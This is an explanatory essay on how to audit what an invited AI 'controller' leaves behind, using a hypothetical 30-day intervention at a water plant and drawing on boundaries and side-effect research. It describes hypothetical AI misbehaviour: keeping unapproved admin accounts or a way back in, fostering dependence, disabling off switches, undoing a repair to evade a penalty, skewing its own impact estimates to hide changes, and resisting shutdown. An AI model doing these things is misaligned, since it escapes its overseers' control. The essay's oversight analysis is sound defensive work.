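# Separating sanctioned lasting changes from illicit persistence after an AI intervention

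## What an invited intervention is and what it leaves behind

A consent-based controller is a hypothetical AI system with wide powers that may intervene in people's affairs only when they invite it to. A hospital, a city or a single person could call it in to deal with a problem they cannot solve themselves, and its authority would end after an agreed period. The idea draws on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and in particular on attempts since 2022 to define what it would mean for a powerful system to leave other agents alone.

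People usually invite an intervention because they want a lasting result, as when they call a plumber to mend a pipe. They would call in a controller for much the same reason, so they cannot check its work by asking whether everything is back as it was. Some of the controller's changes should stay and others should be removed, and those that should be removed may include some that let the controller keep influencing its hosts' affairs after its authority has ended.

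### Boundaries and consent

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave the notion of leaving agents alone a mathematical form in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the world into the inside of a living system, its environment, and a boundary between the two, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a national border. The boundary has a passive part, through which the environment affects the system (perception), and an active part, through which the system affects the environment (action). A boundary is intact when the environment reaches the inside only by way of perception. Critch measures departures from this condition as a quantity of information, which he calls infiltration. Write V, A, P and E for the present states of the inside, the active boundary, the passive boundary and the environment, and V′ and A′ for the inside and the active boundary one step later. Infiltration is then the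 conditional mutual information

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

aggregated over time. In words, it is how much better an observer who already knows V, A and P could predict the system's next inner state and next action by also looking at the environment. When the quantity is zero, the system's behaviour follows entirely from its own decision rule, a function from its present state and perceptions to what it does next.

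The decision rule makes room for consent. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch doesn't count this as a violation if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running and Bailey opens up because of that rule. An invitation to a controller would work the same way, with the crossing legitimate because it resulted from the other party's own decision rule.

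David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wants to use boundaries as a minimal safety rule for powerful AI. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with the researcher Chris Lakin, he says he aims to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. A flat ban on crossing boundaries would be too strict, and his example is surgery. A patient may consent to a surgeon cutting into them to remove a cancerous tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the blade at the skin, and the patient could do nothing about it. The remedy would be what he and Lakin call a boundary protocol, roughly an agreed procedure by which agents open their boundaries to one another. Dalrymple attributes the full vision of such protocols to Critch and thinks it would be strictly better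 than his own approach if it worked. He says he does not see how to fill in the mathematics, so for now the part of the theory that deals with consent has only examples.

One commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* argues that people must constantly cross any boundary wide enough to guarantee safety, so the scheme becomes a theory of implied consent in which the boundary is redundant. This objection is less damaging for a controller that waits for an explicit invitation, because the invitation is what authorizes the intervention and the boundary only marks where one is needed. The difficulty then becomes how to word the invitation.

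Consent does not always settle the matter either. The discussion under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) accepts that a patient's consent removes any conflict in the surgeon's case, but holds that in many other cases consent does not cancel a violation. Public bodies are difficult for another reason. A commenter on the Dalrymple dialogue notes that the boundaries of property and municipalities depend on local law and custom and vary widely, unlike the boundary of a person's body. Who may open a city's boundary is therefore a legal question, and most of the city's residents will never have given any consent.

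### How long the mandate lasts

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system well beyond human ability, with a deliberately narrow mandate. This night watchman would keep the peace between states and prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that could stop it from doing its job. National governments would still handle small crimes and disputes. The major powers would write down its duties in advance as a compromise, with exceptions where they could not otherwise agree (he mentions Taiwan), and some body like a court would settle ambiguities later. Beyond these core duties, Neyman also wants the night watchman to block extortion in negotiations between countries and premature claims to space. One commenter complains that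 such additions go well past what a night watchman is for.

Neyman is less definite about how the mandate ends. He thinks the night watchman should prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its makers agree on when they create it. Amending or retiring it should be hard and should take a consensus of the world's major powers. He would leave those powers unnamed in the text, because the United States and China may no longer matter as much in 10 or 100 years. He thinks of the arrangement as a transition, and his intuition is that such a limited role can avoid locking much in, but he sets no end date. Another commenter observes that a negotiated exit may depend heavily on what happens if the parties fail to agree on one. Under Neyman's terms, the night watchman would stay in place if they failed to agree.

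The night watchman also acts without being asked, intervening when it detects a threat within its remit. Dalrymple's proposals are closer to a controller with a fixed term. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), he replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown timer, so that people can change course periodically, and he would extract from the AI only plans for bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, over finite time horizons. The timer also gives an AI system less reason to gather power, because the system would have to benefit from that power before time runs out. An earlier draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), suggested limiting the top-level policy to some number of decades, but Dalrymple has since marked that draft as largely outdated.

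None of these proposals describes a controller that intervenes case by case, on request, and must then account for what it leaves behind. That controller combines consent from Critch and Dalrymple, a time limit from Dalrymple, and a narrow purview from Neyman. The time limit sets when the controller must stop acting, but it doesn't undo what the controller has already changed. A password it set or a procedure it rewrote on the second-last day is still in place the week after, and works just as well whether or not anyone remembers it.

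### Why "put everything back" is the wrong test

Ending an intervention should not require reversing every difference it made, because some of those differences are what the intervention was for. In Dalrymple's example, a patient goes to a surgeon to have a tumour removed, and a surgeon who had to restore the prior state would have to put it back.

The rule also fails if it allows things to be missing afterwards but nothing to be added, because surgeons leave some objects in patients on purpose. Ontario Health's *Unintended Foreign Object Left in a Patient Following a Procedure* (2026) sets out how Ontario hospitals should report forgotten objects. It classes a sponge or towel left inside a patient as a "never event", something that should not happen at all, regardless of whether it did harm and whether staff found it in hospital or after discharge. It excludes sutures, stents and medical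 devices that the surgeon means to leave, as well as objects that the surgeon leaves because removing them would be too risky. The same operation may therefore leave both an intended suture and a forgotten sponge in a patient, and a comparison with the patient's prior state would show both only as new objects.

The opposite rule, that whatever the surgeon leaves is part of the treatment, is wrong because a surgeon can leave a sponge behind by accident. The mistake can also go unnoticed for years, as with a California woman whose sponge, the *Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory* reports, was found four years after abdominal surgery.

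The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) objects to calling surgical items left in a patient "foreign bodies", a term it reserves for things like swallowed batteries or bullets. A surgical sponge belongs to the hospital, and the staff used it on purpose. It is called a "retained" item because nobody intended it to remain. Its presence is legitimate during the operation and becomes a fault only when the surgeon closes the wound with the sponge still inside. Similarly, a controller may need full access to do its job, and having had that access is no offence, but keeping it afterwards may be.

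Unlike the medical rule, a rule for controllers must depend on whether someone else approved what was left behind. Ontario Health sorts objects largely by what the surgeon intended, which is reasonable where the surgeon answers to the patient, a hospital and a licensing body. Applied to a controller, that rule would let it authorize whatever it chose to leave. A hidden account would be acceptable if the controller had left it on purpose but not if the controller had forgotten to remove it.

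### Terms

The vocabulary below is stipulated. It fixes ordinary words for a problem that the boundaries literature touches on without naming its parts.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Controller | The AI system with wide powers that may use them only when someone invites it |
| Requester | The person or body that invites the controller in |
| Affected party | Anyone who did not issue the invitation but lives with its results |
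| Invitation | The grant of authority, with its purpose, limits and end date |
| Exit | The moment at which that authority ends |
| Prior state | How things stood when the invitation began |
| Baseline | The state that serves as the comparison for the result |
| Approved baseline | The state that the authorised approvers accept as the new normal after exit |
| List of permitted changes | The written record of which changes may outlast the intervention, in what form and for how long |
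| Rollback | Returning a changed thing to an earlier recorded state |
| Compensation | A new action that makes up for an effect that nobody can roll back |

A leftover change is any difference that the controller made and that remains after exit. The term implies no blame and covers both the missing tumour and the sponge. If a valid approval covers the change, it is a sanctioned change. An unapproved change that gives the controller no continuing access or influence is an incidental leftover. The sponge is an example, since it does the patient no good but gives the surgeon no power over her. Illicit persistence is an unapproved leftover change that preserves the controller's access, influence or indispensability. Surgery has no everyday example of this, but a surgeon who implanted, without asking, a device that only he could adjust would be a hypothetical one.

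The definition includes indispensability because a controller can gain power over people without ever entering where it was not welcome. A commenter on the 2023 compilation describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until humanity can no longer run things alone, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep people alive. On a narrow reading, it has respected everyone's boundaries throughout. The post's author replies that an AI that had promised its support would be committing a kind of theft by withdrawing it. That may be right, but the promise is broken only when the support is withdrawn, which is too late to help anybody. The dependence exists before then and should be checked for when the controller exits.

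Whether the controller meant to keep its hold makes no difference to the classification. An administrator's account that the controller forgot to close gives the same access as one that it hid, and if a requester had to prove bad intent first, that access would stay open during the argument. A controller can also keep power without wanting it. Dalrymple warns in his 2023 list that the easiest plan for an AI to find may involve an unacceptable degree of power-seeking and control over irrelevant variables. A search for efficient plans can produce such a plan with no ambition behind it. Good motives do not excuse keeping access that nobody granted, such as a login kept to respond faster to the next emergency.

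Approval matters as much as effect. If the authorised approvers agree that the controller may keep reading certain sensors for a year, that access is a sanctioned change, however much influence it brings. The access may still add to entrenchment, which is an increase in what the controller can bring about, or in how hard it is to do without, that lasts beyond its invitation. Entrenchment is broader than illicit persistence because it can also result from a series of approvals that each looked sensible, particularly where nobody had clearly fixed the baseline.

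### A water authority invites a controller

In a hypothetical example, a water authority serves 400,000 people. Its dosing system, which measures treatment chemicals into the water, fails and the staff cannot get it working safely, so the authority invites a controller for 30 days. The authority is the requester. The people who drink the water are affected parties, since they did not issue the invitation and will live with the results. The prior state is the state on the first day, so it includes the broken dosing system.

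At exit, 240 things differ from how they were when the invitation began. Of these, 60 changed through other people or ordinary events, as happens in any month at a large utility, and the other 180 changed through the controller.

Restoring the prior state would bring back the failure that prompted the invitation and undo 60 changes the controller didn't make. Accepting everything because the water is safe again would keep all 180 of the controller's changes, including any that leave it a way back in. All 180 are leftover changes, but the total doesn't show how many are sanctioned, incidental or illicit. The authority also has to find out the split between 60 and 180, because comparing the first day with the last shows 240 changes but not who made them.

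## Choosing the state to compare the result with

Anyone judging what the controller left behind at the water plant must first choose a state to compare the plant with. AI researchers met this problem in work on side effects, which are damage an AI system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to. An agent carrying a box across a room may break a vase in its path, and no designer can list every object it should leave alone. A common remedy is to penalize the agent for disturbing things in general, which requires a baseline state to measure the disturbance against.

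Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the usual form of the penalty for agents that learn by reinforcement, that is, by trying actions and collecting rewards. At each time step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures how far sₜ₊₁ is from that baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets. With a sensible β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes only a little longer, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette. The baseline and the distance measure are separate choices, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

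The water authority would use its baseline to inspect the result at exit, whereas these researchers build theirs into training. The known failures still matter to the authority because a wrong baseline gives a wrong list of faults, and a controller trying to pass the inspection has much the same incentives as an agent trying to avoid a penalty.

Inspecting what changed is also a different task from judging how well the controller performed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the baselines of side-effects research, which measure impact, from reference values for performance. Kosoy proposed one such reference value in 2021: the expected performance of an agent that hands every decision to a human. For the water authority, this is how well the staff would have coped alone for 30 days. It would help the authority decide whether the invitation was worthwhile, but a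 controller could beat it easily and still leave an unapproved account behind.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest distance measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Its weakness is that the penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

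d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states in it. R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. It equals 1 if the agent is already in s, and otherwise shrinks by a discount factor for every step the agent needs to get there. If the discount factor is 1, R is the chance that the agent can ever reach s. The formula averages, over all states, how much less reachable each state is from the current state than from the baseline, counting states that have become easier to reach as zero.

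Suppose a toy plant has a valve that is open or closed and a filter that is intact or ruined, which gives four states. In the baseline, the valve is closed, the filter is intact and the controller can reach all four states. Without discounting, permanently ruining the filter scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, because the controller can no longer reach the two states with an intact filter. Only opening the valve scores 0, because the controller can close it again. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used in their experiments, opening the valve scores about 0.005, because some states are now one step further away.

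Relative reachability counts only losses, which is a serious gap when judging a controller. An extra administrator account lets the controller reach new states and takes none away, so it scores zero. Krakovna and colleagues saw a related effect in a small test where an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. When they compared the agent with one that did nothing, penalties that counted only losses let it disable the switch, while penalties that also counted gains did not. They warn, however, that counting gains can also keep an agent from making improvements that people want. A later measure, attainable utility preservation, can count both gains and losses.

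Neither kind of score shows whether a change is good or bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

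### The starting state

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, written s′ₜ = s₀. For a controller, this is the prior state. It requires no forecast or simulation, and it works well where the agent is the only source of change.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where the environment changes without the agent's involvement. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent has to cross the room, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty measured from s₀ has a reason to take the food away. In the experiment it did so, scoring 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, even with the best of eight values of β between 0.1 and 300. An agent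 with no penalty scored 0.8. They call this behaviour interference. The agent stops other people's changes because the penalty doesn't distinguish them from its own.

Interference also occurred in a larger setting. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, trained agents on a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. Some boards contain spawners, which create new live cells at random. Agents penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value destroyed the spawners rather than let new patterns grow. The penalty made them less safe towards these patterns than agents trained without it.

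At the water plant, this baseline would count the repair and the 60 outside changes as faults. A controller that expected such an inspection would have an incentive to stop the staff from replacing a worn pump in the third week, since the new pump would count as a difference. It could pass perfectly only by preventing all changes to the plant and leaving the dosing system broken.

### The state without the controller

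Krakovna and colleagues consider a baseline that removes other people's changes from the comparison. This inaction baseline, written sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state that would exist at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the restaurant, the customer would eat the sushi even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes that change and the agent gains nothing by interfering. Agents with this baseline came close to the best possible score.

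"Done nothing" can mean that the agent was present but idle, or that nobody switched it on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent's presence may influence its surroundings. For instance, once the water authority has called in a controller, its staff may stop trying to fix the dosing system themselves. For an invited controller, it is therefore better to read "done nothing" as meaning that nobody invited it.

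The inaction baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue while the vase stays intact. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Agents with the discounted form of relative reachability did this after collecting their reward, and scored 0. Without discounting, the loss-counting version avoided the problem, but only because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so was never penalized.

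The water authority would face the same problem. If it had never invited the controller, its dosing system would presumably still be broken on day 30. Comparing the real plant with that state correctly excludes the 60 outside changes but counts the repair as a deviation, so a controller trying to minimize deviations could break the system again after the authority had accepted the work. The imagined plant may also be in worse condition than the real one was on day 1. A month of unsafe water could have led to illness and emergency supplies, and nobody would want the real plant brought closer to that state.

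### The state without the last action

Offsetting disappears if the baseline is updated at every step. The stepwise inaction baseline, sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, is the state that would exist at time t if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back on the belt does not reduce the penalty. All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline did well in both the sushi and the vase tests.

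Stepwise inaction remains in use. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, reviewed the same three baselines and chose it because it avoids penalising an agent repeatedly for one action and gives no penalty for doing nothing. Their agent has to smash a water vat when a person is trapped inside and should otherwise leave vats whole. Nobody can mend a smashed vat in their test, so the agent never has anything to clear away afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and generalises how it scores an action and sets the weight of the penalty, but not its baseline.

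Stepwise inaction is close to useless for an inspection at exit. If the controller's last action made one of its 180 changes, the baseline already includes the other 179. For example, a bypass valve that the controller opened on day 5 has been part of the baseline since day 6.

Delayed effects can escape the penalty in the same way. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole just after the drop, and by the time it hits the ground, the breakage is already part of the default outcome. Researchers address this with inaction rollouts, which forecast what would follow from each of the two compared states if the agent did nothing more. Only the forecast with the falling vase ends in a breakage, so the agent is penalized at the moment of the drop. At a water plant, the forecast would have to cover effects such as a script that the controller set to run a month after exit.

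An inspector could instead add up the stepwise penalties for all 30 days. That total includes every step, but it may grow both when the controller opens the bypass and when it closes it, so undoing the change doesn't reduce the penalty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a penalty, devised by Griffin and colleagues in 2022, that does fall when the agent undoes a change. Each step's penalty is the change in the agent's distance from the baseline since the previous step, so it is negative when the agent moves closer. Over the whole run, the intermediate distances cancel and only the final one remains, scaled by a discount. This correctly handles a valve that the controller opened and closed again, but it still requires a baseline for the final state.

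Splitting a large change into small steps can also hide it from a step-by-step comparison. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), a theoretical working paper on insuring AI agents, proposes a way to prevent this. E is the agent's accumulated exposure, and a function Φ converts exposure into a charge. The charge for each action is Φ(E after the action) − Φ(E before it), so the charges over a run of T steps add up to Φ(E at step T) − Φ(E at the start), however many steps the agent uses. This guarantee holds only inside one accounting unit. An agent could avoid it by spreading its actions over separate sessions or legal entities, unless the contract links them, and a series of separate invitations to a controller would have the same problem. Exposure in Chen's model also can't fall, so the agent gets no refund for removing what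 it added.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that does nothing will crash. If the crash is the baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. On day 12, the controller is dosing the water by the minute. If it suddenly stopped, the plant would send out untreated water, and almost anything the controller does looks good compared with that. Lindner and colleagues consider designing a safe default for continuous control an open problem. An authority can at least name a better default for its own plant, such as the staff taking over under emergency procedures.

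### When undoing is wanted

Before it leaves, a controller may close its accounts, return its passwords and shut a temporary valve. These steps literally offset its earlier actions, but the authority would be unhappy if the controller skipped them. For an exit, a rule against all offsetting is therefore as wrong as a rule that always rewards it.

Victoria Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika (2020), illustrates this in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* with an agent that must open its front door to go to the shop. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues discuss a version in which wind then blows in and knocks over a vase. Even with forecasts of delayed effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same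 whether or not it closes the door behind it.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish the door from the vase on the belt by how each relates to the task. The open door was a means of getting to the shop, so closing it again is welcome. The unbroken vase is a consequence of the rescue, and such a consequence is often why someone set the task. The researchers suggest drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others, and finding the node that stands for the completed task. The agent should leave alone the nodes that follow directly from that node, and may undo other changes.

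In the water case, the completed task is a working dosing system. This makes the water safe, which may in turn let a school that closed for lack of safe water reopen. The bypass valve and the administrator account came earlier, as means of making the repair, and the controller should undo both at exit. Clean-up at exit is therefore almost entirely the wanted kind of offsetting. The controller should still leave a record, because deleting the logs along with the account would hide what it had done.

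Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the causal test requires someone to have the graph and so far covers only tasks with a definite goal state. It could be applied to "mend the dosing system" but not to "keep the water safe this summer". A consequence of the task may also be unwelcome. If the repair leads the operators to stop practising manual dosing, they become more dependent on whoever maintains the new system, yet the test would class that change as one to protect. People therefore still have to decide whether they want to keep a change, even when the graph shows where it came from.

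Rewarding the agent only in states where the task remains done would let it offset its other effects without giving it a reason to undo the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result might also lead the agent to ignore harm in those states, that many tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a new incentive to prevent its own shutdown. The last objection is serious for a controller with a 30-day invitation, because if it were rewarded for every day the dosing worked, it would benefit from still being there on day 31.

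In the comments on her post, Vika describes a variant for tasks with occasional rewards. It restarts the inaction baseline from the state in which the agent last earned a reward. At the plant, accepting the repair on day 18 would restart the baseline from that day's state. The repair would then be safe from offsetting, but so would any account or password the controller had set up by day 18.

Whether it is desirable to undo a change also depends on timing. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting is often desirable, but they warn that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions that rely on it. Thirty days may be long enough for people to make such decisions. For example, if a food factory restarted production because its water pressure had risen, it would suffer if the controller quietly restored the old pressure on the last day, even if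 nobody had approved the rise.

### An agreed target state

The wanted comparison state contains the repair and the new pump but neither the bypass nor the account, and no standard baseline matches that description. An agreed target state would. No cited source proposes one, and the definition here is a new construction out of their parts:

s* = s₀ + N + P

Here s₀ is the prior state, N stands for the changes the controller did not cause, and P stands for the changes the authorised approvers permitted. The plus signs mean that the changes are applied to the state in turn. The result is the state the plant would be in at exit if the controller had made the approved changes and changed nothing else.

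The target state differs slightly from the inaction baseline with the repair added. Without the controller, the authority might have hired water tankers, but the approved repair made them unnecessary, so the target contains no tankers. The target also includes changes that the controller prevented. If the staff had planned to retire an old filter in the second week and the controller delayed this without approval, the filter is out of service in the target, and its continued use counts as a difference.

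The table compares the four candidate states on five items at the plant. In this example, rain filled the reservoir, the staff replaced the pump on their own schedule, the approvers permitted only the repair, and the controller's last action was to send a final report.

| Item | Starting state | Never acted | Without last action | Agreed target | Found at exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing system | Broken | Broken | Working | Working | Working |
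| Reservoir level | 70% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Pump | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Bypass valve | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed | Open |
| Controller's administrator account | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |

Comparing the result with the starting state flags all five items as faults, although three are as they should be. Comparing it with the never-acted state flags three, including the repair. Comparing it with the stepwise state flags none, so the inspector would miss the valve and the account. Only the comparison with the target singles out these two items, which are the ones that need attention. The inspector needs only a list of differences from the target, not a distance measure. The list includes the account as well as the valve, even though the account scores zero under relative reachability. It can also reveal missing work, such as a repair that the controller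 promised and never finished.

The table inevitably favours the target because its second-to-last column contains the right answers, which someone had to supply. In the discussion under her post, Vika explains that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, so that an agent isn't penalised for effects it did not cause. Stating what *should* happen usually requires human input specific to the environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

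That is a good reason for researchers to avoid a target state when they want an agent to behave well in any setting, but a weaker one for a water authority that has one plant and has to state the purpose of its invitation anyway. Specifying the target still takes effort, and mistakes in the specification do harm. Any change the approvers forget to permit becomes a change to remove. If they approved the repair but overlooked the new sensor calibration it depends on, a faithful return to the target would break the dosing system again. How the permitted changes are written down therefore matters as much as the definition. The approvers may also accept further changes after exit, in which case the approved baseline will differ from the target.

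### What would have changed anyway

The other difficulty is establishing N. For a pump that the staff replaced, a work order may be enough. For a reservoir level, a pressure or a monthly chemical bill, someone has to estimate what the figure would have been without the controller's unapproved actions, which is hard because these figures also vary for other reasons.

In SafeLife, spawners make each run of the board different, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare the agent's result with a range of possible states. They run a copy of the board without the agent for the length of the agent's episode, then keep running it and sample 1,000 states. They also keep running the board that the agent left behind and sample 1,000 states from it. For each type of cell, they work out how often it occupies each position in the two samples. They then measure the difference with the earth mover's distance,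 which is roughly the effort needed to shovel one heap of earth into the shape of another.

Two samples differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells even when neither contains an agent. This noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of states in the sample, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states. A water utility with ten years of monthly records has only 120, which by the same rule would give noise of nearly 29%. That figure only indicates the scale of the difficulty, because a water plant differs from a game board.

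The method also assumes that the board keeps passing through the same mix of states, so that later moments can be used as alternative versions of the present. This is a reasonable assumption for Wainwright and Eckersley's patterns, which soon settle down or regrow. But a water utility changes permanently when it replaces a main or gains a suburb, so a month from eight years ago may be a poor guide to the current one.

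Lindner and colleagues recommend a similar step for penalties in general, following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein. They would compare the probability of a state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over every outside disturbance. Trivial differences can make a single imagined history diverge from the real one, as happens with weather, and every action then appears to have a large effect. As of 2021, they knew of no penalty that used this approach. SafeLife's measure comes close, but Wainwright and Eckersley intend it for grading agents and warn against training on it.

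For the water authority, ranges suit quantities that normally fluctuate. If the reservoir is usually between 65% and 90% full at that time of year, 82% needs no explanation. But a wide range can also hide a change that the controller made for its own purposes. Ranges are of little use for accounts and permissions, because an administrator login for the controller wouldn't result from ordinary variation.

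Better forecasting may help with the quantities in between. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) tests ways to estimate how a system run by a language model would have performed if the user had asked for something different. Its method, counterfactual generation, came closer to the true alternative than two others on every measure, even though one of them had access to the real system. The experimenters could check the estimates because they knew the true alternative. The authority can't check its own estimate this way, because it will never observe how its plant would have run that month without the controller.

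It also matters who makes the estimate. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that calculates its own impact uses its own model of the world for both the baseline and the deviation, which gives it an incentive to distort that model. A controller could hide an unapproved change by forecasting that the staff would have made it anyway. If it forecasts that they would have opened the bypass in the fourth week, the open valve becomes part of N and is no longer listed as a difference.

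Chen's scheme partly addresses this by giving every action a safe default for comparison, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract sets these defaults beforehand so that an operator can't pick a flattering one after seeing the charge. The authority can't specify the rainfall in advance, but before day 1 it can decide which records and method will be used for the estimate and who will make it. It should choose someone other than the controller.

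## Agreeing on the permitted lasting changes before work begins

The agreed target state includes the changes that the authorised approvers have permitted, so the approvers have to list those changes, and they should finish the list before day 1. Until then, they can act on an objection by deleting a line from the list. By day 30, the staff have built routines around the controller's changes, and the controller may be the only party that knows how they fit together, so acting on an objection would disrupt a working plant.

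The form of this list is new, but several parts of it come from methods that medical regulators, European lawmakers and computer security specialists already use to approve changes in advance.

### What an entry contains

An entry begins with the thing changed, described clearly enough that two inspectors would pick out the same object. For computer systems, Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues (2011) recommend giving each managed item an unambiguous identifier and placing every component in exactly one item, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) manual *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*. NIST withdrew the original edition in October 2019 and replaced it with the current update.

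The list of permitted changes needs to cover settings as well as equipment and code. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a personnel department that uses software to rank job applicants and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own interface. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may shift.

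The second field is the allowed final form, in terms an inspector can check. For example, staff can measure whether the chlorine level at the plant outlet is between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams per litre, but almost any result could count as "better dosing". The entry also needs a purpose, and the permission covers only that purpose. If the approvers allow a sensor link for detecting dosing faults, nobody may use it to study each household's water use.

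The entry also needs an expiry date and an owner after exit, who must be able to alter or remove the change without the controller's help. A repair may reasonably have no expiry date, but the approvers should have to write that down. The entry then needs a method of reversal and a note of anything that nobody can reverse. Johnson and colleagues recommend keeping enough information about each item to rebuild it from scratch. That is a good standard for the list too, because a rollback requires a record of the earlier state.

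The last field is whether the change needs the controller to keep working. A repaired dosing system could satisfy the other six fields and still run on a program that only the controller can adjust, which would leave the authority dependent on the controller from day 31. Three entries for the water authority might look like this:

| Field | Dosing program | Sensor calibration | Sensor link |
|---|---|---|---|
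| Thing changed | Control program and settings for the chlorine pumps | Calibration values of the 12 chlorine sensors | Data link from those sensors to the controller |
| Allowed final form | Keeps chlorine at 0.5–1.0 mg/L at the outlet; staff hold the code and all passwords | Readings within 0.05 mg/L of hand samples; new values on file | One-way; chlorine readings only; no means of sending commands |
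| Purpose | Safe automatic dosing | Accurate readings for the dosing program | Early warning if the dosing fault returns |
| Owner after exit | Head of treatment | Instrument technicians | Control room supervisor |
| Expiry | None; review after one year | Next routine calibration, six months after exit | One year after exit, when the link shuts off automatically |
| Reversal | Switch to manual dosing, since the old program is faulty | Restore the values recorded on day 1, with dosing on manual | Disconnect the link; nobody can recall readings already sent |
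| Needs the controller? | No; staff run it alone on days 28 to 30 | No | Yes; the plant must run safely without the link |

The earlier version of the dosing program is the one that failed, so going back to it would be no use. Reversing the repair therefore means dosing by hand, which is possible only while some of the staff still know how. The calibration has its own entry because the new program depends on it.

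The sensor link is the only one of the three that gives the controller continuing access, so it deserves the closest scrutiny even though it is technically the simplest. The approval no longer covers the link if it runs past its one-year term or if someone alters it to carry commands.

### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the closest working model. Manufacturers often want to improve the AI in a medical device after it goes on sale, but a significant change generally requires a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe its planned changes in the original application. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer may then make those changes without applying again.

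The current guidance, issued in August 2025, replaced a version from December 2024. Its recommendations are not binding, but the exemption is statutory. The FDA's 2024 version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations* explains that Congress added section 515C to the law on medical devices in December 2022. Under that section, a change that would otherwise need a new application does not need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. Other changes can still require a new submission, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

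A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol gives the steps for developing, testing and introducing those changes, including acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. The impact assessment covers the plan's benefits and risks, and the measures to reduce those risks. According to an FDA summary of the 2025 guidance, the methods in the protocol should match the listed modifications, and the manufacturer should assess the modifications both individually and together.

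The entries for the water plant resemble the first part of such a plan. A protocol would add the steps for reaching the final form. For example, the staff could run the new dosing program alongside manual dosing for three days, without letting it control the pumps, and reject it if its doses differed from the manual ones by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre. This would catch a program that reached the right chlorine level on the last day after a week of unsafe water.

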